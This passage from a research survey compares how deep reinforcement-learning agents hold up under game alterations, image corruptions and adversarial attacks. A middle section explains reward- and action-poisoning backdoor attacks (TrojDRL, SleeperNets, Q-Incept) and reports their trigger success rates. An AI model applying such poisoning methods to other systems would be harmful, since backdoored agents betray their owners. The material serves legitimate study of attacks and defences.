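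The remedies were more useful when the agent could continue training on the new version. In Hero, after another 50 million frames, the agent trained with the remedies scored 4,105, while the agent trained without them scored 497. The original network had therefore learned something reusable, even though its policy failed on the new version.

### Simplified games and human players

A drop in score is more revealing when the new game is easier. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) changed running games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In their altered Pong, the computer's paddle stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is. They tested a few people, at least three per game, who had practised on the original games, as well as agents trained with PPO.

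| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
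| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong result confirms that these agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Their scores fell by nearly 29 points when the opponent stopped following the ball, even though the ball was as visible as before and the agents could learn the altered game. People scored about the same in both versions, though they played badly in both.

The Kangaroo result is less clear. An agent trained on the version without enemies also scored 0, probably because punching enemies is an easy way to score and the agent rarely finds other ways by chance. The drop to 0 may therefore be due to poor exploration in both versions rather than overfitting to the first.

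A larger study that included DQN, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested trained agents on 17 games and recruited about 130 people to play 15 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The alterations included stopping all the traffic in Freeway and moving the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

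Blüml and colleagues measured each player's change in score after subtracting the score from random play in each version of the game. On this scale, −100% means the player does no better than random play in the altered game. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. IMPALA, the pixel-based agent that coped best, lost more than half its score in ten games. DQN and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more.

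People always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also had more room to improve than agents that were already near the maximum score. Neither point explains why trained agents did so much worse in games that had become easier.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests with new versions of more than 45 Atari games, written so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the games scored lower under most changes, including simplifications. The software can train an agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card, so testing many changes is practical. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score isn't always a failure to generalize. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards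 separately.

### Blur, rotation and brightness

Changes to the whole picture can also defeat a DQN without being fitted to its weights. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, blurred, rotated or shifted the screen, changed its brightness and contrast, or added compression artefacts. The impact of a change is the share of the possible loss that it causes:

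impact = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest score)

An impact of 1 means the agent gets the lowest possible score. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997 on a Double DQN in Bank Heist, slightly more than the 0.982 from an attack computed from the agent's own network. In Pong, a rotation of 3 degrees cut the average score to −20.6.

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN.

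| Impact of change | Bank Heist: SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

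Robust training gave almost no protection here, except that blur hardly affected SA-DQN in Bank Heist. The blur may be an unfair test in Pong, because it erases the ball if applied after the program shrinks the screen. The ball is then only about one pixel wide and two high, and the blur replaces each pixel with the median of a 3-by-3 block.

Korkmaz also concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents than adversarial training. The table doesn't support this, because nearly every agent collapsed at these strengths. Tests that varied the strength of each change provide better evidence. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 grey levels made a robustly trained agent collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one.

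This is consistent with the certificates for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, which cover changes of up to one grey level per pixel, but it shows how much the pattern of a change matters. An ordinary DQN can lose every point in Pong after a fitted change of one grey level, yet an ordinary agent in Korkmaz's test tolerated a uniform change twenty times as large.

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, while brightness changes affect the whole picture, so training against one leaves the agent exposed to the other. This can't be the full explanation, because robust training with calculated bounds covers every pattern of change within its size limit, including a uniform shift of one grey level. The agent may have learned to rely on features that are stable within that limit but fail just beyond it.

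The later paper *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats the conclusion that certified adversarial training limits generalization. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) cites the same concern as a reason to detect attacks instead of training agents to withstand them.

### Where robustness carries over

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of corruption protects CIQ from another. These are average CartPole scores with 20% of observations corrupted:

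| Trained on | Noise | Gradient attack | Black-out | Frozen frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 195.1 | 165.2 | 158.2 | 167.8 |
| Gradient attack | 162.8 | 195.0 | 152.4 | 162.5 |
| Black-out | 131.3 | 121.1 | 195.3 | 145.7 |
| Frozen frame | 161.6 | 135.8 | 147.1 | 195.2 |

The protection partly carried over. CIQ's lowest score was 121.1, above DQN's highest score of 85.7 in the same tests. A version of CIQ trained on both noise and the gradient attack scored 195 against each one alone and against a mixture of the two.

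The effects of noise and attacks are probably much more similar in CartPole than in Atari games. A stack of four CartPole observations has only 16 numbers, so by the weighted-sum estimate used earlier for Atari, the worst perturbation would be about √16 = 4 times as harmful as typical noise of the same size. For a stack of Atari screens, it would be 168 times as harmful. Training with noise may therefore protect a CartPole agent from a one-step attack but not an Atari agent.

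Korkmaz's results on Atari show that protection from small pixel changes mostly does not extend to rotations and shifts. There is even less reason to expect this protection to help when the game itself changes. Robust training teaches an agent to keep its action when the picture is slightly wrong, but when the Pong opponent stands still, the picture is accurate and an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle needs to act differently.

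Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied a related problem in the cooking game Overcooked, using agents that were not DQNs. Before play began, they placed an extra onion or dish on an empty counter, in a position chosen to do the most harm. They concluded that existing robust training methods may not suit such changes. Their own method first trained agents to act in the altered kitchens much as they had in the original, then continued training them on reward in both.

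## Whether the findings hold for other agents and tasks

Results from Atari don't always hold for other agents or tasks. The clearest example is TrojDRL, a backdoor attack by Kiourti and colleagues. It made agents in six Atari games take a chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when a small patch appeared on the screen. Later tests with other games, tasks and reward limits gave very different results.

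### A backdoor that depends on the task

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, used two small examples to prove that no fixed rewards like TrojDRL's +1 and −1, however large, can work on every task. In one, a different action leads to enough later reward to outweigh the bonus for the attacker's chosen action. In the other, the agent should take a short path but learns to take a longer one because of the bonus, so its ordinary play suffers and its owner may notice.

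They pointed out that earlier attacks had worked on Atari without any formal analysis of why, and tested their own attack, also called SleeperNets, on robot navigation, driving and stock trading as well as video games. SleeperNets waits until an episode ends and then edits the record from which the agent learns. On each altered step, it sets the reward to

1 (for the chosen action) or 0 (for any other) − γ V(s′)

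where V(s′) is an estimate of the next state's value. The subtraction cancels the future, so the chosen action is worth 1 and every other action 0. If the estimates are exact, the best policy on altered screens is always to take the chosen action, and the best policy on normal screens stays the same.

These edited rewards can be conspicuously large. In Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) therefore required every attack to keep its rewards within the range the task had already given.

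If an attacker can offer a reward of at most 1, it may be unable to change which action the agent prefers. For example, one action might end the episode with no reward, while the other earns 1 on every later step, which is worth 99 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Even if the attacker adds a reward of 1 to the first action, the agent still prefers the second.

A new attack, Q-Incept, avoids this limit by changing the recorded action. It uses its own DQN to find steps where the agent took a valuable action, adds the trigger to those screens, and records that the agent took the attacker's chosen action instead. In the example, the chosen action now appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100. The table shows how often PPO agents took the chosen action when the trigger was present, averaged over five training runs.

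| Task | Steps altered | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge (driving) | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

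TrojDRL failed on the driving and network-defence tasks and on three of the four Atari games, so the difference between Atari and other tasks doesn't fully explain the failures. Breakout is probably easy to attack because the action chosen for the attack was to do nothing, which the player can often do for several steps without harm. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can lose the game at once. In Highway Merge, a crash ends the episode, and the task gives only positive rewards, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger.

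Kiourti and colleagues also tested TrojDRL on Q\*bert, where it succeeded with far fewer altered screens. The agents used different learning algorithms, but Rathbun and colleagues also ran the Q\*bert attack with and without the reward limit and found that the limit greatly reduced its success. DQN's usual reward clipping would not have the same effect on TrojDRL's original rewards, because it allows any reward from −1 to 1. In a game that never gives negative rewards, a rule that rejects them would block the −1.

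### Filters that do more harm than the attack

A DQN that receives a short list of numbers instead of pixels can react quite differently to attacks and defences. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) introduced a software library for comparing how agents react to them. The paper tested DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on Lunar Lander, which has 8 inputs, and on a highway driving task with 25. Like DQN, SAC learns from a replay memory, but it trains a separate policy network and can choose continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine.

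Mohan and colleagues tested six trained agents under four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence). They ran 600 episodes of each of the 192 combinations, spread over five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05. All the defences alter the observation just before the agent receives it, so the results don't apply to robust training methods such as SA-DQN.

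The table shows each agent's return averaged across the budgets, scaled so that 1 is the same agent's return with no attack or defence. Smoothing averages the last three observations. Rounding limits each input to 16 levels. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

| Task, agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Rounding | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
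| Lunar Lander, DQN, PGD | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −2.02 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.39 | −0.63 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

In Lunar Lander, the detector must have lowered the DQN's score far more than any attack did, because the score with the detector was almost the same under every attack. When the detector rejects a genuine observation, the agent has to act on an old one.

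Mohan and colleagues' description of smoothing as consistently strong fits the Lunar Lander results fairly well, but not the highway results. On Lunar Lander, smoothing helped SAC most under the most damaging attack. On the highway task, where the attacks had done no harm, it nearly halved SAC's score. Smoothing averages three observations, and this average lags behind the true state, which may explain the loss. On Atari, the averaging could turn the Pong ball into three faint balls.

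The DQN lost more to FGSM than to PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. The library's PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so it changes an input by the full budget only if every step pushes that input in the same direction. FGSM always uses the full budget. This weak version of PGD may explain the result.

The PPO results provide little evidence about PPO's robustness. On Lunar Lander, the agent had learned poorly, and small perturbations sometimes raised its score. On the highway task, its relative score was 1.000 under every attack and defence in the published table, so it may have learned to ignore most of its input.

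### Why Hopper and Atari scores are hard to compare

Li and colleagues also tested PPO agents on four simulated robots in MuJoCo. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the undefended agent scored 3,081 without an attack and 2,923 under random noise. An attack guided by the agent's value estimates cut the score to 2,035, and the learned attacker SA-RL cut it to 79.

The PPO agent in Hopper kept two thirds of its score under the attack based on value estimates, whereas PGD cut the undefended DQN's Road Runner score to zero. This doesn't show that PPO is more robust than DQN, because Hopper has 11 inputs and the Atari agent had 7,056. By the weighted-sum estimate used earlier, the worst perturbation would be about 3.3 (√11) times as harmful as typical noise of the same size in Hopper, but 84 (√7,056) times as harmful on Atari.

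The budgets don't share a scale either. Hopper's budget of 0.075 is 19 times the Atari budget of 1/255, but it applies to positions and speeds instead of brightness. The robot also applies continuous forces instead of choosing among joystick moves. Finally, PGD was used to stop the DQN from choosing its highest-valued action, while the attack on Hopper was used to find observations that would lead to low-value actions.

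Even the ranking of attacks can change across agents and tasks. SA-RL was the most damaging attack on the undefended Hopper agent, but Sun and colleagues' DQN still scored 20 out of 21 in Pong while under that attack. In Hopper, SA-RL has to learn to change only 11 numbers instead of a whole screen.

### Findings that repeat

Weak attacks make agents look safer than they are on robots as well as on Atari. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested a PPO agent that used 34 inputs to control a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground, the agent's reward was 0.975 without an attack, 0.967 under random noise and 0.932 under FGSM. The paper's own attack, which learns which inputs to concentrate on, cut the reward to 0.623 with the same budget and made the robot fall in four of ten episodes. Testing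 with FGSM alone would have shown a loss of about 4% instead of 36%.

Robust training usually helps outside Atari too. The table gives each PPO agent's lowest average score under Li and colleagues' six attacks. CAR-PPO applies the idea behind CAR-DQN to PPO, and the version in the table uses PGD to find harmful observations during training.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
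|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 1,286 | 993 | 1,171 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 336 | 997 | 426 | 1,064 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | −213 | 1,443 | 1,327 | 2,270 | 4,860 |
| Ant (four legs) | −3,107 | 2,355 | 2,364 | 1,830 | 3,099 |

All four defences beat ordinary PPO on every robot, but the evidence is less consistent than on Atari. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tested PPO agents on the same robots with the same budgets. Its version of SA-PPO did worse than ordinary PPO on Walker2d (281 against 540), and WocaR-PPO did worse on Ant (−637 against −404). Whether a defence appears to work can therefore depend on the training run and settings.

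CAR-PPO's results also depend heavily on how much extra weight it gives to large errors. On Walker2d, the three settings that Li and colleagues tried gave lowest scores of 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362, and the table includes the best of them. In Road Runner, by contrast, CAR-DQN performed similarly over a wide range of weightings.

On Atari, protection often weakened when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with SAC on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength withstood attacks of that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones.

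They suggest adapting the attack's strength to the situation. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It has time to recover from a strong attack on open ground, but the same attack on the bridge may make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing useful. Their method limits the attack so that the agent can still achieve a share α of the return at stake. If the best possible return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with α = 0.6 the agent must still be able to achieve at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

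A network estimates the return for each possible attack strength, and the program usually chooses strengths that preserve the required share. With α = 0.6, the agent scored higher than agents trained at fixed or random strengths, both with and without an attack. These results come from one robot, with three training runs per setting.

### Findings that depend on the agent or task

Random noise barely affected DQNs in Sun and colleagues' tests on Pong and Road Runner, but it can be very harmful elsewhere. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* compares undefended PPO and SAC agents on the same robots. "Worst" is an agent's lowest average score under any of the attacks.

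| Robot (inputs) | PPO: clean | Noise | Worst | SAC: clean | Noise | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d (17) | 3,895 | 3,953 | 540 | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| Ant (111) | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |

Noise alone reduced SAC's score on Ant by 85% but hardly affected PPO's. The task and the budget were the same, so the difference must come from the agents. The budget of 0.15 may be large enough for noise to disrupt some ways of walking but not others.

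SAC was robust on Hopper, losing only 7% under the worst attack. The paper suggests this may be because SAC's training objective rewards varied actions. If so, the benefit depends on the task, since SAC collapsed on the other three robots.

How much performance a robust agent loses depends on which ordinary agent it is compared with. In Li and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah without an attack, CAR-PPO scored 5,053 and ordinary PPO scored 5,048, so robustness did not lower the score. But ordinary SAC scored 10,985. Even under noise, ordinary SAC scored 6,411, more than the three most robust SAC agents in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, which scored 5,798 to 6,127.

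Without an attack, those three agents scored between 5,881 and 6,350, little more than half of ordinary SAC's score. A robust agent that scores in this range appears to sacrifice no performance if the baseline is PPO, but a lot if it is SAC.

VALT-EPS, the most robust of the three, still scored 4,647 under the worst attack. During training, it finds harmful observations using the agent's own value estimates instead of training a separate attacker. It needed 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, compared with 10 million for PPO agents trained alternately with an attacker.

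Defences designed for DQN may also be hard to adapt to other agents. WocaR protected DQNs on Atari, but the same paper's SAC version performed inconsistently across the four robots. One likely reason is that WocaR looks for the worst action an attacker could cause. A program can do this in Pong by checking every joystick action, but the forces on a robot's joints have too many combinations to list.

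### Untested combinations

None of these experiments isolates the effect of pixel input. Researchers could isolate it by training the same algorithm on one task twice, once from pixels and once from a list of numbers, and using equally strong learned attackers against both agents. Yang and colleagues used both versions of CartPole, but mainly to study faults and simple attacks.

The filters in *RoAd-RL* also need testing on Atari screens. Mohan and colleagues suggest that rounding may work better on images than on short lists of numbers, but they tested no images. They leave robust training, certificates and black-box attacks to later versions of the library.

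The agents in these studies play games, drive simulated vehicles, defend computer networks, trade stocks or control robots. None of the experiments compares them with agents built on language or vision-language models, so the results provide no data for predicting how such agents would respond to the same attacks.
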